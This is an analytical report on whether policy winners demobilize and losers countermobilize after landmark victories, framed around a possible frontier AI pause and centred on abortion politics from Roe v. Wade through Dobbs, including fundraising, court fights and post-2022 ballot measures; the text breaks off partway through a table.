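# Winner demobilization and loser countermobilization after landmark policy victories, and what they suggest about a frontier AI pause

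## The claim and the ways to test it

A landmark policy victory is a law, ruling or order that gives one side of a long dispute most of what it sought. Winner demobilization is a fall in the winning side's members, money, activity or attention after such a victory, and loser countermobilization is a rise in the same things on the losing side. Activists and political writers often combine the two into one story, in which the winners relax, the losers organize, and some years later the losers undo the result. The standard example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling in which the US Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion. The Court overruled it in 2022. Other possible examples are National Prohibition, the consumer and environmental laws that Congress passed around 1970, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

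The story bears on the proposal for a frontier AI pause, in which a government would halt the training of AI models more capable than the strongest existing ones, either for a set time or until developers meet set conditions. If it were enacted, its supporters would have won a landmark victory over some very rich companies and would then have to keep the pause in place.

The story combines three claims: the winners' effort falls, the losers' effort rises, and the losers' growth, helped by the winners' decline, reverses the outcome. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Winners may go quiet because nobody is attacking the law, and losers may organize for decades without changing anything. A policy may also fall for reasons that have little to do with either side's effort, such as a recession or new judges. Reversal can mean formal repeal, erosion through smaller measures, or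 the expiry of a policy that nobody renews.

Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, uses "backlash" broadly to mean widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change. The resistance may come from voters, spontaneous protest or campaigns led by elites, and Patashnik notes that it does not always end in reversal. Evidence of a backlash is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the whole claim.

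### Measures and baselines

Membership, annual income and the number of newly founded organizations show how much effort a side is making. Lobbying records show how much of that effort goes into legislatures and agencies, and election results show whether it reaches voters. Later laws, rulings, budgets and enforcement show whether the policy victory was reversed.

Effort and outcome need separate measures because they often move in opposite directions. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004), a review of three decades of research on social movements, notes that American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached their widest audiences when government policy was most hostile and the official routes to influence looked closed. They were also least likely to get the policy they wanted at those times, so any influence they had would show up as an unwanted policy that did not go through.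 Protest against the Vietnam War led Congress to vote more often on whether to continue the war, but it did not lead Congress to vote to stop it.

Testing the claim requires more than one measure of effort. Meyer warns that combining all forms of participation into one total can hide changes, since some forms rise while others fall. A movement that stops marching after a victory may have turned to committee work, and counting only marches would make that change of method look like demobilization.

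Every measure also needs a baseline from before the victory. If a winning organization's membership grew by 10 percent a year before its victory and by 2 percent a year afterwards, it would reach a record high every year, but after five years it would be almost a third smaller than if the earlier rate had continued. Similarly, if the losers were already growing quickly before their defeat, the defeat may not have caused any of their later growth.

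The year of the victory is a poor baseline. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), a study of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights. A winning side compared with the height of its own campaign will therefore nearly always seem to have demobilized. The losers may also react before they lose. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) examines the US Senate elections of 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, held rallies across the country. Democratic voting increased most in the counties with the most rally activity. The prospect of a conservative victory seems to have been enough to mobilize Democratic voters, at least where opposing organizations presented it to them as a threat. The baseline should therefore cover several years and, where records allow, begin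 before the final campaign.

### Why effort might shift to the losing side

The simplest mechanism is threat. People are thought to give time and money more readily to prevent or undo a loss than to protect a gain they already have. The evidence Meyer collects mostly fits this idea. Bad policy news and distance from policymakers both seem to help mobilization, while visible activism is least likely when a president embraces the activists' aims and invites them into the White House. The pattern appears among environmentalists and on both sides of the abortion dispute.

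The claim has important exceptions. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, *Brown v. Board of Education*, was a victory for the civil rights movement, and activists used it to recruit and to press the same demand elsewhere. In the American women's movement, demobilization followed defeats and government neglect. Meyer reconciles the two patterns by who the activists are. Well-established constituencies, such as the largely middle-class environmental and peace movements, turn to protest when they lose access to government, while marginal groups need some official opening before they can mobilize. On this account, well-connected winners are the most likely to go quiet. The theory behind it has done only moderately well in tests, partly because researchers disagree about what should count as a political opportunity.

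Another mechanism concerns who bears the costs. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest does not by itself produce an organization. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave nothing, so each member has a reason to let the others pay. This is the free-rider problem. In material terms a contribution is worth making only if

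*increase in the chance of success × the member's own stake > cost of the contribution.*

Suppose a law costs ten companies $100 million each and gives 100 million people a benefit worth $20 each. The winners gain $2 billion in total, and the losers lose $1 billion. If $5 million of lobbying raises the chance of repeal by ten percentage points, it saves each company an expected $10 million, so any one of them should pay for it even if the other nine do nothing. A beneficiary has only $20 at stake and cannot noticeably change the odds. The losers may well run the larger campaign, even though they have less at stake in total.

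Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, applies similar reasoning to laws that serve consumers or people on low incomes. The beneficiaries may lack the incentive or the capacity to defend such a law, while its opponents build a strong coalition against it. But the argument depends on how a law distributes losses, and it predicts much less where many people each lose a little. It also fits material interests better than moral ones, since people who donate out of conviction don't weigh what their own small donation will achieve.

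Defeat may also give a divided side a single goal, because opponents who wanted different things before a law passed can all want it repealed afterwards. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, describe such a coalition against action on climate change. It includes free-market think tanks, coal and oil groups, and the American Sheep Industry Association. In their account, a shared identity formed in reaction to a common threat unites such groups.

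In data on more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018, organizations opposing climate action were more likely to exist in countries with more extensive environmental policies and institutions. After controlling for other factors, they were not more likely to exist in countries with larger oil revenues, higher emissions per head or more industry. This is some of the broadest evidence for loser countermobilization, and it suggests that the money at stake doesn't fully explain the opposition. But it is a correlation, and the outcome measured is whether a country has any such organization, so it doesn't show how strong the opposition became or whether it reversed any policy.

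Finally, losers can contest a decision in another venue, such as a court, a legislature, an agency, a state or a ballot measure. SoRelle (2025), in a review of Patashnik's 2023 book *Countermobilization*, describes how the many points of decision in American government let groups "shop" for officials they can persuade. For example, as supporters of gay rights in the United States gained access to the centre of government between 1974 and 1999, opponents lost theirs and turned more often to local referendums. Vidomus (2011), in *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, a Czech review of research on countermovements, reports the case as a reason to doubt that either side has a fixed position inside or outside the system.

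A side that loses nationally can still win something in another venue, such as a state. This makes measurement harder, because a national total may miss a campaign that has moved to the states.

### Which losers organize

These mechanisms operate after many defeats that produce no lasting opposition. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), set out three conditions that favour the rise of a countermovement, a movement that forms against another movement. In Vidomus's summary they are:

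- The original movement shows clear signs of success. It gets its issues onto the public agenda, attracts the media or influences legislation.
- Its goals threaten the interests of some group. A dispute over one stretch of forest provokes less opposition than a dispute that people understand as being about family, prosperity or freedom.
- Elites are willing to support the opposition, because they have concluded that a countermovement could turn events around.

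Meyer and Staggenborg also expected such conflicts to start and persist more easily in federal countries, where different levels of government can compete, than in unitary ones. Vidomus cites later research on Israel as a counterexample. Israel has a unitary government, but its social divisions were deep enough to sustain two opposing movements.

Mayer Zald and Bert Useem argued in 1987 that a crushing victory can prevent a countermovement by leaving opponents paralysed and without hope of changing the result, though such victories are rare. If they were right, a countermovement is most likely after a win that is large enough to alarm the losers but leaves them some prospect of reversing it.

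Patashnik separates the motive to fight a policy from the means. A motive may come from concentrated costs, a threat to a group's status, benefits for people seen as undeserving, or a policy that ignores what voters want. Means are the organization and resources that let a group act on its motive. In SoRelle's account, the 2023 book adds a third requirement, opportunity, which depends on the venues open to opponents. The distinction is useful because any controversial decision makes people angry, and their anger is a poor guide to who will still be funding a campaign ten years later.

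To show how common backlash has become, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that mention the word "backlash." The peak years were 1964 (171 articles) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights, while by the 2010s they covered many more fields, including health care, trade and immigration. Most described conservative reactions.

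Patashnik rightly calls the count a rough indicator. It tracks how often one newspaper uses a word, so a change in journalistic habit would look like a change in politics. It also cannot show what share of victories provoke resistance, because the victories that met none leave no articles to count.

SoRelle objects that the definition of backlash is too broad. Groups that stand to lose money normally lobby, and calling this backlash may add nothing to older theories of interest groups. SoRelle suggests keeping the word for reactions to a loss of status. But when we ask whether victories last, a company defending its profits matters as much as a citizen defending a way of life. The objection still matters for measurement, because a company that lobbies no more after a defeat than before it has not countermobilized.

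Matthew Lacombe's article *Post-Loss Power-Building* (2021), which Patashnik cites on the question of means, treats defeat as something that can change the losing group's identity and its ability to act together. If so, the groups most likely to grow stronger after a loss would be those whose members already share an identity and whose organizations can turn a shared grievance into dues and votes. Scattered people who have each lost some money would have much less to build on.

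*Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, the gun policy study, also suggests that steady income matters. It found that gun control and gun rights groups both grew during policy fights, but the gun rights groups, which had more stable revenue and depended far less on moments of public attention, kept growing for longer. A movement needs a lasting organization, rather than a temporary surge after a defeat, to wait years for an opening.

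### The opposing prediction

Research on policy feedback, which studies how existing policies affect who takes part in politics and what they want, mostly suggests the opposite. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics," and many later studies have described how policies create their own defenders. In *Policy Feedback*, Béland, Campbell and Weaver (2022) describe the pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War. As Congress expanded the pensions, membership of the main veterans' organization, the Grand Army of the Republic, increased. The organization then set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions. In this case, the winners increased their effort because of their victory.

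Officials can do the same work. During the Second World War, Social Security, the federal pension programme enacted in 1935, faced strong opposition and did not yet have many recipients. Its administrators protected it from cuts and later lobbied for its expansion.

Feedback of this kind is not automatic. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a programme for poor families, had a politically weak constituency and ended in 1996. Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, has been more durable, and Béland and colleagues suggest that allies such as state governors can make up for beneficiaries' political weakness. They also acknowledge that researchers have studied self-reinforcing policies much more than self-undermining ones.

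Patashnik traces this imbalance to the theory's origins in the study of the postwar welfare state. In that period, many Republicans accepted an active federal government and the parties competed less intensely. Conservatives did not try to repeal Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Now that the parties are further apart and majorities are narrow, losers have more reason to keep fighting after a law passes.

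The two predictions are compatible if they apply to different policies. A pension gives identifiable people something they would notice losing. A ban or a halt mostly prevents harm, and the people it protects may never know that it protected them. Its organized beneficiaries are more likely to be the officials who enforce it and any businesses that profit from it. Such a policy should be more exposed to countermobilization than a pension, unless its supporters find another way to sustain their effort.

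### Three questions for each case

1. Did the winners' effort fall below its earlier level and trend? The comparison should cover several years before the victory, and it should distinguish a real decline from a move out of protest and into lobbying, litigation or administration.

2. Did the losers' effort rise above its own earlier level and trend? The timing matters, since a rise that began before the defeat needs another explanation, and so does the source of the money, since it affects how long the rise can last.

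3. Did the outcome reverse, and did the change in effort cause it? The case for a causal link is stronger if the losers' growth came first, if reversal went furthest in the places where they grew most, and if the winners failed to contest decisions that they had the means to contest. It is weaker if a change of judges, an economic shock or the policy's own results would have ended it anyway.

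## Abortion after Roe v. Wade, 1973 to 2022

The Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in January 1973, by seven votes to two. The ruling allowed states to ban abortion only after viability, when a fetus can survive outside the womb, and only with exceptions for the woman's life and health. It struck down laws in 46 states and the District of Columbia, by the legal writer Jeffrey Rosen's count.

Campaigners for abortion rights had won much less from legislatures. According to Greenhouse and Siegel's *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (2011), 12 states passed reform laws between 1967 and 1970. These laws let medical committees approve an abortion for reasons such as the woman's health, sexual assault or a likely birth defect. Only Alaska, Hawaii, New York and Washington allowed abortion without restriction early in pregnancy.

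Abortion did not yet divide the parties as it does now. In a Gallup poll from the summer of 1972, 64 percent of Americans agreed that the decision should belong solely to a woman and her physician. Republicans were more likely to agree (68 percent) than Democrats (59 percent).

### Opponents before and after the ruling

Opponents of abortion had organized well before Roe. The Catholic Church fought reform bills state by state, and in April 1967 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops decided to act nationally as well. One bishop had warned that the number of states with reform campaigns had grown from 12 to 31 since the previous September. The conference gave its Family Life Bureau $50,000 for the first year, and the bureau began funding the National Right to Life Committee, a network for local groups that had previously had little contact. The Church also gave local chapters meeting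 rooms, office equipment and a steady supply of recruits.

By the early 1970s these opponents were winning. Reform bills failed in 12 states in 1971 and 1972. In Michigan, the opposition at the start of 1970 was the state's Catholic conference and a handful of doctors, ministers and lawyers. Two years later it could hire an agency to spend $250,000 on radio and television advertising, and it defeated a referendum that had broad public support. New York's legislature voted in 1972 to repeal the liberal law it had passed in 1970, and the law survived only because Governor Nelson Rockefeller vetoed the repeal.

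*Roe* wiped out these gains. In interviews with the sociologist Kristin Luker in the following decade, many anti-abortion activists remembered the ruling as a complete shock. James McFadden, who later led the Ad Hoc Committee in Defense of Life, told donors that before 1973 he had expected the churches to handle the matter and had not wanted to get involved.

Shames (2005), in *Mobilizing Against Backlash*, counts at least 11 major groups that abortion opponents founded in the seven years after *Roe*, including the American Life Lobby, the Pro-Life Action League and three political action committees. The count is a little generous because it includes the Catholic bishops' "Pastoral Plan," which was a programme rather than an organization, and Concerned Women for America, which worked on many issues besides abortion. Shames reports that opponents had done some organizing before 1973 but nothing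 on this scale. She gives no matching count for the seven years before the ruling, so we can't tell how much faster new groups appeared after it.

Political Research Associates (2000), a group that studies and opposes the American right, also describes a dramatic jump in the movement's membership after *Roe*. It says that the movement was active long before the ruling and that *Roe* revived rather than created it.

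The closest thing to a longer data series is a student project, Pruitt's *The Abortion Social Movement* (2004), which collected founding dates for groups in a national directory of associations. It found 116 groups, 26 of them without a date. Anti-abortion groups were more likely to appear around a short list of landmark events that included *Roe* (a correlation of 0.38), while abortion rights groups were not (−0.18). But the correlation between anti-abortion foundings and a fuller list of major court cases was only 0.08. The short list came from a history of the conflict whose author already knew when each side had grown, so the relationship may be partly circular. The data also leave out groups that had closed. The project is therefore weak evidence that opponents of abortion reacted to defeat.

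After 1973, abortion opponents first sought a constitutional amendment to ban abortion. An amendment requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and they never obtained one. The Senate also set aside ordinary anti-abortion bills in 1982 and 1983, largely because their supporters in Congress disagreed about strategy, as Suzanne Staggenborg notes in *The Survival of the Pro-Choice Movement* (1995).

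The opponents did better with smaller measures. They persuaded Congress to restrict funding, and they promoted state laws that required waiting periods, a husband's consent or particular warnings to patients. *Identity Contests* (Ziegler, 2015) describes how lawyers in Chicago developed a strategy of defending such laws by treating *Roe* as a valid precedent in court while trying to empty it of content and expose what they saw as its faulty logic. When the Supreme Court began to accept some of their arguments, the rest of the movement put its resources behind this approach and favoured bills the Court might uphold. The strategy needed less public support than a national ban, which the movement could not have won through ordinary politics.

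The strategy also affected the movement's choice of allies. In the early years, some activists believed that a right to life implied help for single mothers and the poor, and they wanted to work with the left. Other, more conservative activists wanted to defend the traditional family against the sexual revolution. Ziegler argues that success in court strengthened the conservatives, because a movement focused on overruling *Roe* had an obvious common cause with people who objected to the Court's decisions on school prayer and busing.

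These allies arrived late. In 1979 Paul Weyrich and Richard Viguerie, two organizers of the conservative New Right, encouraged the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell to form the Moral Majority, which mobilized evangelical voters. Weyrich proposed making abortion its central issue because it could divide the Democrats. But he later insisted that evangelicals had entered politics because the federal government threatened the tax exemptions of Christian schools that did not meet rules against racial discrimination. The Southern Baptist Convention did not endorse an amendment against abortion until 1980, the same year the Republican platform first called for judges who respected "the sanctity of innocent human life."

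The losing side countermobilized after *Roe*, but the coalition that eventually overturned the ruling was much larger than the one that lost in 1973. Many members of the later coalition had ignored or tolerated the ruling at the time.

### Abortion rights groups after their victory

The leading single-issue organization on the winning side was NARAL, which activists founded in 1969 as the National Association for the Repeal of Abortion Laws and later renamed the National Abortion Rights Action League. Changes in its membership and income after January 1973 are the test of whether the winners demobilized.

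In *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, Staggenborg (2024) writes that the impetus passed to abortion opponents after *Roe* and that abortion-rights supporters found it harder to mobilize. Neither she nor Shames gives membership or income totals for the period, so the argument rests more on description than on figures. Staggenborg also rejects the idea that the abortion-rights movement collapsed. Her 1995 article describes it as having "grown stronger since achieving its greatest victory."

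She explains its survival in two ways. First, organizations such as NARAL became more professional and formal, which made them easier to maintain and better at lobbying and litigation. Before 1973 the movement had plenty of energy but no strong organizations. Its activists held demonstrations and referred women to doctors, and in Chicago a feminist group called Jane performed abortions itself. Legalization made much of this work unnecessary, so a decline in it would not by itself amount to demobilization.

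Staggenborg's other explanation is that opponents kept attacking. Each new restriction gave abortion rights groups something to resist and a reason to ask for money. When a campaign called Operation Rescue blockaded clinics in the late 1980s, local activists defended the clinics and escorted patients inside.

Pruitt summarizes the growth of the two sides from Staggenborg's 1991 book on the movement:

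| Period | Event at the start | Abortion rights groups | Anti-abortion groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1973 | – | Slow expansion | – |
| 1973–1976 | *Roe* | Growth | Rapid expansion |
| 1976–1983 | Congress restricts funding | Rapid growth | – |
| 1983–1989 | Court strikes down state and local restrictions | Growth | Rapid expansion |
| From 1989 | Court allows more restrictions | Rapid expansion | – |

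In this summary, abortion rights groups grew in every period but fastest after defeats, while their opponents grew fastest after abortion rights victories. The pattern fits the theory that threat mobilizes people better than success does, but not the stronger claim that winners demobilize, because abortion rights groups still grew after they won.

NARAL's clearest surge came in 1989. In January, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, a case about Missouri's abortion restrictions, and in July it upheld several of them. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by November, NARAL's membership had risen that year from about 200,000 to 350,000, and its budget had more than doubled to $9 million. NARAL, now called Reproductive Freedom for All, claims in *Congress Must Deliver on Reproductive Freedom* that an estimated 500,000 people attended a march in Washington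 it helped organize in response to the case.

Barbara Craig and David O'Brien, in a 1993 book that Shames cites, write that donations to the large national abortion rights organizations, and their membership, had fallen before *Webster*. This is the best sign of winner demobilization in the case, but it appeared more than a decade after *Roe* and could instead reflect more recent victories. In 1983 the Court had reaffirmed *Roe*, and in 1987 abortion rights groups had helped defeat a Supreme Court nominee who opposed it. Facing South's *NARAL's New Way* (1984) described NARAL's membership as still growing in response to increasingly strident opponents.

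Money is an imperfect measure of concern, as later spending totals show. In 2004 more than a million people joined the March for Women's Lives in Washington, and abortion rights groups spent more on that year's elections than they had before. But Women's eNews' *Spending on Pro-Choice Vote Surges* (2004) attributes part of the increase to a new campaign finance law. The law restricted broadcast advertising by many other groups shortly before elections but exempted qualified membership organizations, so donors could fund ads through NARAL that its competitors couldn't run.

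### Evidence from fundraising letters

Shames wanted to know whether *Roe* itself helped the two sides raise money. She collected all 241 fundraising letters from 1980 to 1994 in the records of the National Organization for Women (NOW), a large feminist group. She had access to them because she worked there part-time. About 39 percent of the letters appealed to existing members, 32 percent sought new members and 25 percent asked people to renew.

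She recorded each letter's main topics and counted its references to the Supreme Court, Congress, the president and NOW's opponents. Abortion was a main topic in 60 percent of the letters, and economic issues such as equal pay were a main topic in 42 percent. The average letter mentioned opponents 5.4 times and the Court 2.4 times.

Her first regression estimates how many times a letter mentions the Court, given its topics:

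*mentions of the Court = 1.1 + 3.3 (if abortion is a main topic) − 1.3 (if economic issues are) − 0.4 (if Congress is) − 1.3 (if the president is)*

A letter whose only main topic was abortion would mention the Court about 4.4 times, while one about economic issues would almost never mention it. The coefficients for abortion and economic issues are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but those for the other two topics are not. Together, the four topics account for about 27 percent of the variation between letters in how often they mention the Court.

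In a second regression, letters about abortion contained 2.3 more references to specific cases, usually *Roe*, than other letters did, holding length and several other characteristics constant. Shames expected these references to increase around the major rulings of 1989 and 1992, but the date of a letter made no significant difference. Her model could have missed the effect, because it tests for a steady rise or fall over the 14 years and might not detect two short peaks.

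Opponents wrote about *Roe* at least as often. It appears in 10 of 15 letters from the Ad Hoc Committee in Defense of Life and 21 of 34 from the American Life Lobby. One five-page letter from Concerned Women for America in 1989 mentions it 14 times, and the group also reprinted parts of NOW's letters to alarm its donors. The opponents' letters were samples the groups happened to provide, so Shames rightly did not run regressions on them.

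These results show what fundraisers thought would work, but not whether it did, because Shames had no data on how much money each letter raised. The main coefficient is also less surprising than it looks, because *Roe* was the law on abortion and almost any letter about abortion would mention it, whether or not the name made people give more.

The letters also cannot show what happened right after the ruling. Shames notes that direct mail became a political tool only in the late 1970s, so there are no letters from 1973. By 1980, the Hyde Amendment, the rise of the Moral Majority and a presidential election had all intervened.

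The letters contain one direct claim about winner demobilization. In several of them, NOW told members that donations had dropped sharply after Bill Clinton, who supported abortion rights, won the presidency in 1992. Patricia Ireland, NOW's president, pleaded with members not to assume they had won and could stop giving. On the other side, Beverly LaHaye of Concerned Women for America gave her members the same warning after Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984.

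Shames concludes that winning often led groups to lose money and members, and she suggests that the same holds for court rulings. This is plausible, especially since the pattern appears on both sides. But fundraisers have a reason to tell donors that money is short, and Shames did not check the claim against either group's accounts. The victories she examined were also elections. Supporters could relax more or less after a constitutional ruling, which may seem permanent, than after the election of a friendly president, who can leave office four years later.

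### From *Roe* to *Dobbs*

*Roe* lasted 49 years. Its first major erosion was the Hyde Amendment of the late 1970s, which barred federal funding for abortions except in narrow circumstances and mostly affected poor women who relied on Medicaid. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 1980, so the government did not have to pay for abortions even though the right to have one remained.

Accounts of the response differ. Reproductive Freedom for All describes one of the largest letter-writing campaigns in the history of Congress. Political Research Associates' *Defending Reproductive Justice* (2018) calls the movement's response ineffective and argues that this let the right restrict access further through state laws. Both could be accurate, since a large campaign can fail. According to The Nation (2026), the first major challenge to Hyde after the 1980 ruling came more than a decade later.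 In 2010 NARAL and Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for access to them, accepted Hyde's limits in the Affordable Care Act. They believed objecting would defeat a bill that extended health insurance to millions of people.

Winner inactivity explains more about the Hyde Amendment than about other events in this period. Many of the movement's supporters kept their access to abortion, and the women who lost coverage had little money or influence. The major organizations did not abandon the issue entirely, but they gave other fights priority for long periods.

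At first, abortion rights groups successfully defended the ruling in the courts. The Supreme Court struck down most state and local restrictions in 1983. Four years later, Reagan nominated Robert Bork, a judge who had publicly opposed *Roe*, and a coalition of abortion rights and civil rights groups helped persuade the Senate to reject him.

*Webster* was the abortion-rights movement's first serious setback in the Supreme Court. The justices left *Roe* standing but gave states more room to restrict abortion and seemed to invite further challenges. NARAL had concentrated on helping individual candidates, but it now set out to create sympathetic state legislatures by targeting vulnerable opponents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pro-Choice Group Targets 9 Politicians*. The change suggests that NARAL had paid too little attention to the states while the Court was striking down their laws.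 Its opponents had been working in those legislatures since the 1960s.

In 1992 the Court decided *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a challenge to restrictions in Pennsylvania. It kept the right to abortion before viability but allowed any restriction that did not place an "undue burden" on women. The Court upheld a 24-hour waiting period and struck down a rule that a wife must notify her husband. Both sides declared that they had lost. Staggenborg suspects they understood that a threat helps mobilize supporters.

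By then, anti-abortion activists had spent more than a decade trying to change the Court, with mixed results. In 1981 the American Life Lobby had asked donors to help block Sandra Day O'Connor, Reagan's first nominee, saying she favoured abortion. The Senate confirmed her, and in 1992 she was one of three Republican appointees who wrote the opinion that preserved *Roe*.

Abortion opponents had more success in Congress after Republicans won both houses in 1994. In her speech *Twenty-Four Years After Roe*, NARAL's leader, Michelman (1997), counts 53 votes on abortion in the next Congress and says her side lost all but five. NARAL had grown greatly since the 1980s, but it could not overcome a hostile majority.

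Donald Trump decisively changed the Supreme Court by appointing three justices between 2017 and 2020. The last of them, Amy Coney Barrett, replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a supporter of abortion rights, shortly before the 2020 election. In June 2022 the new majority overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

Abortion rights supporters were active in these years. Women's marches took place across the country from 2017, and protesters dressed as characters from *The Handmaid's Tale* demonstrated against new state bans. But they could not stop the appointments, because their opponents held the presidency and the Senate. If inactivity contributed to this part of the reversal, it must have done so earlier, by affecting who won elections. Trump won in 2016 by narrow margins in a few states, so a larger effort by abortion rights groups could have changed the result, as could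 many other things. The timing of vacancies on the Court also mattered, and neither movement controlled it.

The winners' inactivity therefore explains part of the erosion of abortion rights after Roe, but little of Roe's reversal. It probably helped the Hyde Amendment survive so long and helped opponents get a head start in the states. The Court's membership changed because the Republican Party committed itself to changing it and then won elections in time to fill vacancies.

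### Whether the ruling caused the opposition

Many writers blame *Roe* for the conflict that followed. According to the legal historian Michael Klarman, the conventional view is that the decision "actually spawned a right-to-life opposition which did not previously exist." Justice Antonin Scalia argued in his *Casey* opinion that *Roe* had raised the issue to the national level and ruled out compromises that states might have reached. The law professor Cass Sunstein suggested in 1991 that the ruling had also damaged the women's movement "by spurring opposition and demobilizing potential adherents," the two effects this report examines.

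Ginsburg made a narrower criticism before she joined the Court. She supported abortion rights but thought the justices should have struck down the unusually strict Texas law and gone no further. In her view, a limited ruling would have let state reform continue and provoked less resistance.

Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) criticizes reliance on courts for a different reason. In Shames's summary, Rosenberg finds that landmark rulings produce little social change by themselves and mostly reflect changes already under way. Shames objects that this overlooks the opposition a ruling can mobilize and the response to that opposition. She also doubts his measures, opinion polls and newspaper coverage, because the activists who drive such conflicts have much stronger views than the average voter.

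Greenhouse and Siegel challenge the idea that *Roe* started the conflict over abortion. Their evidence about the Catholic campaign shows that the opposition had money, a national network and several victories before 1973. The bishops were reacting to growing support for reform in legislatures and among the public, not to a court ruling. This is enough to refute the version of the claim that Klarman summarized.

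The same evidence is a problem for Ginsburg's view. State reform had stalled by 1971, so it is unclear what progress a limited ruling would have preserved. The Church had also opposed the modest laws of the 1960s, under which a woman needed a medical committee's approval. People who thought abortion was murder would not have accepted a smaller right to it. Greenhouse and Siegel find no sign that a time limit earlier than viability would have satisfied them.

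A limited ruling might still have kept some later recruits out of the movement. McFadden lived in New York, where abortion was already legal, but he became an activist only after *Roe*, so the national ruling mattered to him in a way his state's law had not. We can't know how many others were like him.

In 1971 and 1972, before the Court ruled, Republican strategists also urged Richard Nixon to attack "abortion on demand" to win Catholic voters from the Democrats. Nixon's supporters called his opponent, George McGovern, the candidate of "amnesty, abortion and acid," although McGovern had refused to back a feminist proposal on abortion rights at his party's convention. In this campaign, abortion stood for a wider set of complaints about feminism, drugs and the protest movement.

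The parties then took years to reach their present positions. No senator asked John Paul Stevens about *Roe* at his 1975 Supreme Court confirmation hearings. Research by Greg Adams, which Greenhouse and Siegel cite, finds that Republicans in Congress did not begin to vote against abortion more often than Democrats until 1979. Republican voters did not become more opposed to abortion than Democratic voters until the late 1980s. A public reaction to the ruling should have appeared sooner and begun with voters rather than politicians.

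Polls support this. In 1972, the Harris survey found that 46 percent opposed legal abortion in the first three months of pregnancy and 42 percent favoured it. By 1975, 54 percent favoured it. Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies past movements to inform present-day advocates, concludes from the history of abortion that legal change without popular support can give momentum to opponents. But *Roe* had at least as much support as opposition. The resistance came from a committed minority, which may be enough for countermobilization.

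*Roe* may still have been important. Greenhouse and Siegel say that conflict before the ruling did not necessarily cause the conflict after it, and they call for more research on the later period. They also accept that the Court may have pushed the dispute into national politics, because only national institutions could reverse its decision. A six-year delay is compatible with this. The strategists of 1979 could not have built a coalition around overruling *Roe* without the ruling, and Ziegler's account of the movement's lawyers suggests how useful that shared target was.

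A yearly count of anti-abortion group members in each state from 1967 to 1980 would help show how *Roe* affected the movement. If people joined because their own state lost its law, membership should have jumped least in the four states where abortion was already available early in pregnancy. If they joined because the ruling mattered as a national symbol, membership should have jumped in those states too. Without these figures, the most defensible conclusion is that *Roe* enlarged a movement that was already growing, but nobody has measured by how much.

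New York gives some idea of what might have happened without the Court. Elected representatives legalized abortion there, and their law still provoked a countermobilization. Within two years, opponents persuaded the legislature to pass a repeal, and only the governor's veto kept the law in place. Roe may have angered more people, but its opponents needed almost half a century and a new set of justices to overturn it.

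## Abortion after Dobbs, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs*. Abortion opponents won the reversal they had sought for 49 years, and abortion rights supporters, who had won in *Roe*, became the losing side. *Dobbs* is a useful second test because the issue and many of the organizations were the same. If victory weakens a movement and defeat strengthens it, anti-abortion groups should have declined after 2022 while abortion rights groups grew.

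The ruling did not itself ban abortion. It left the matter to the states, and most Republican-controlled states began to enforce bans.

### Donations

Donations to abortion funds began to rise before the Supreme Court ruled. These funds are small charities, many run by volunteers, that help patients pay for abortions and travel. A draft of the opinion leaked on May 2, 2022, and by the end of the month a yearly appeal for the funds had raised a record of more than $2.4 million, Fortune (2022) reported. In the five months after the ruling, their national network raised over $8 million. That was more than four times what individuals had given it in all of 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Abortion Funds Face Slowdown in Giving a Year After Supreme Court Ruling* (2023).

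This "rage giving" faded within a year. Beaty and Gamboa (2023), in *One year after the end of Roe, 'rage giving' to abortion access*, describe a clinic in Memphis whose spring appeal raised $2,000 in 2021, $150,000 in 2022 and $40,000 in 2023. The 2023 total was almost three-quarters lower than in 2022 but still twenty times that of 2021. Some large foundations also moved their money from states with bans to states where clinics could still perform abortions.

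Abortion funds' activity held up better than the stories about donations suggest. According to the National Network of Abortion Funds' *2025 Membership Enrollment Survey* (2026), the funds helped 82,000 people in 2022 and 158,000 in 2025, while their average spending per abortion rose from $188 to about $396. Multiplying these figures gives total spending of roughly $15 million in 2022 and $63 million in 2025. The later surveys cover July to June. If the 2022 survey did too, its figures come almost entirely from before the ruling and are a fair baseline.

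Requests doubled as well, from about 117,000 to 234,000, so the funds helped around the same share of callers (70 percent, then 68 percent) but turned away twice as many people. Nearly a third of the funds had to pause their hotlines early, for reasons that included lack of money. Some funds fared better, such as Colorado's Cobalt Abortion Fund, whose spending rose every year from just over $200,000 in 2021 to almost $2.5 million in 2025 (KUNC, *Colorado abortion fund saw 84% increase in spending to pay for procedures*, 2026).

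### Ballot measures

Between August 2022 and November 2026, voters decided 22 statewide measures on abortion, and the abortion rights side won 17 of them.

| Election | Abortion rights side won | Abortion rights side lost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Kansas | – |
| November 2022 | California, Kentucky, Michigan, Montana, Vermont | – |
| November 2023 | Ohio | – |
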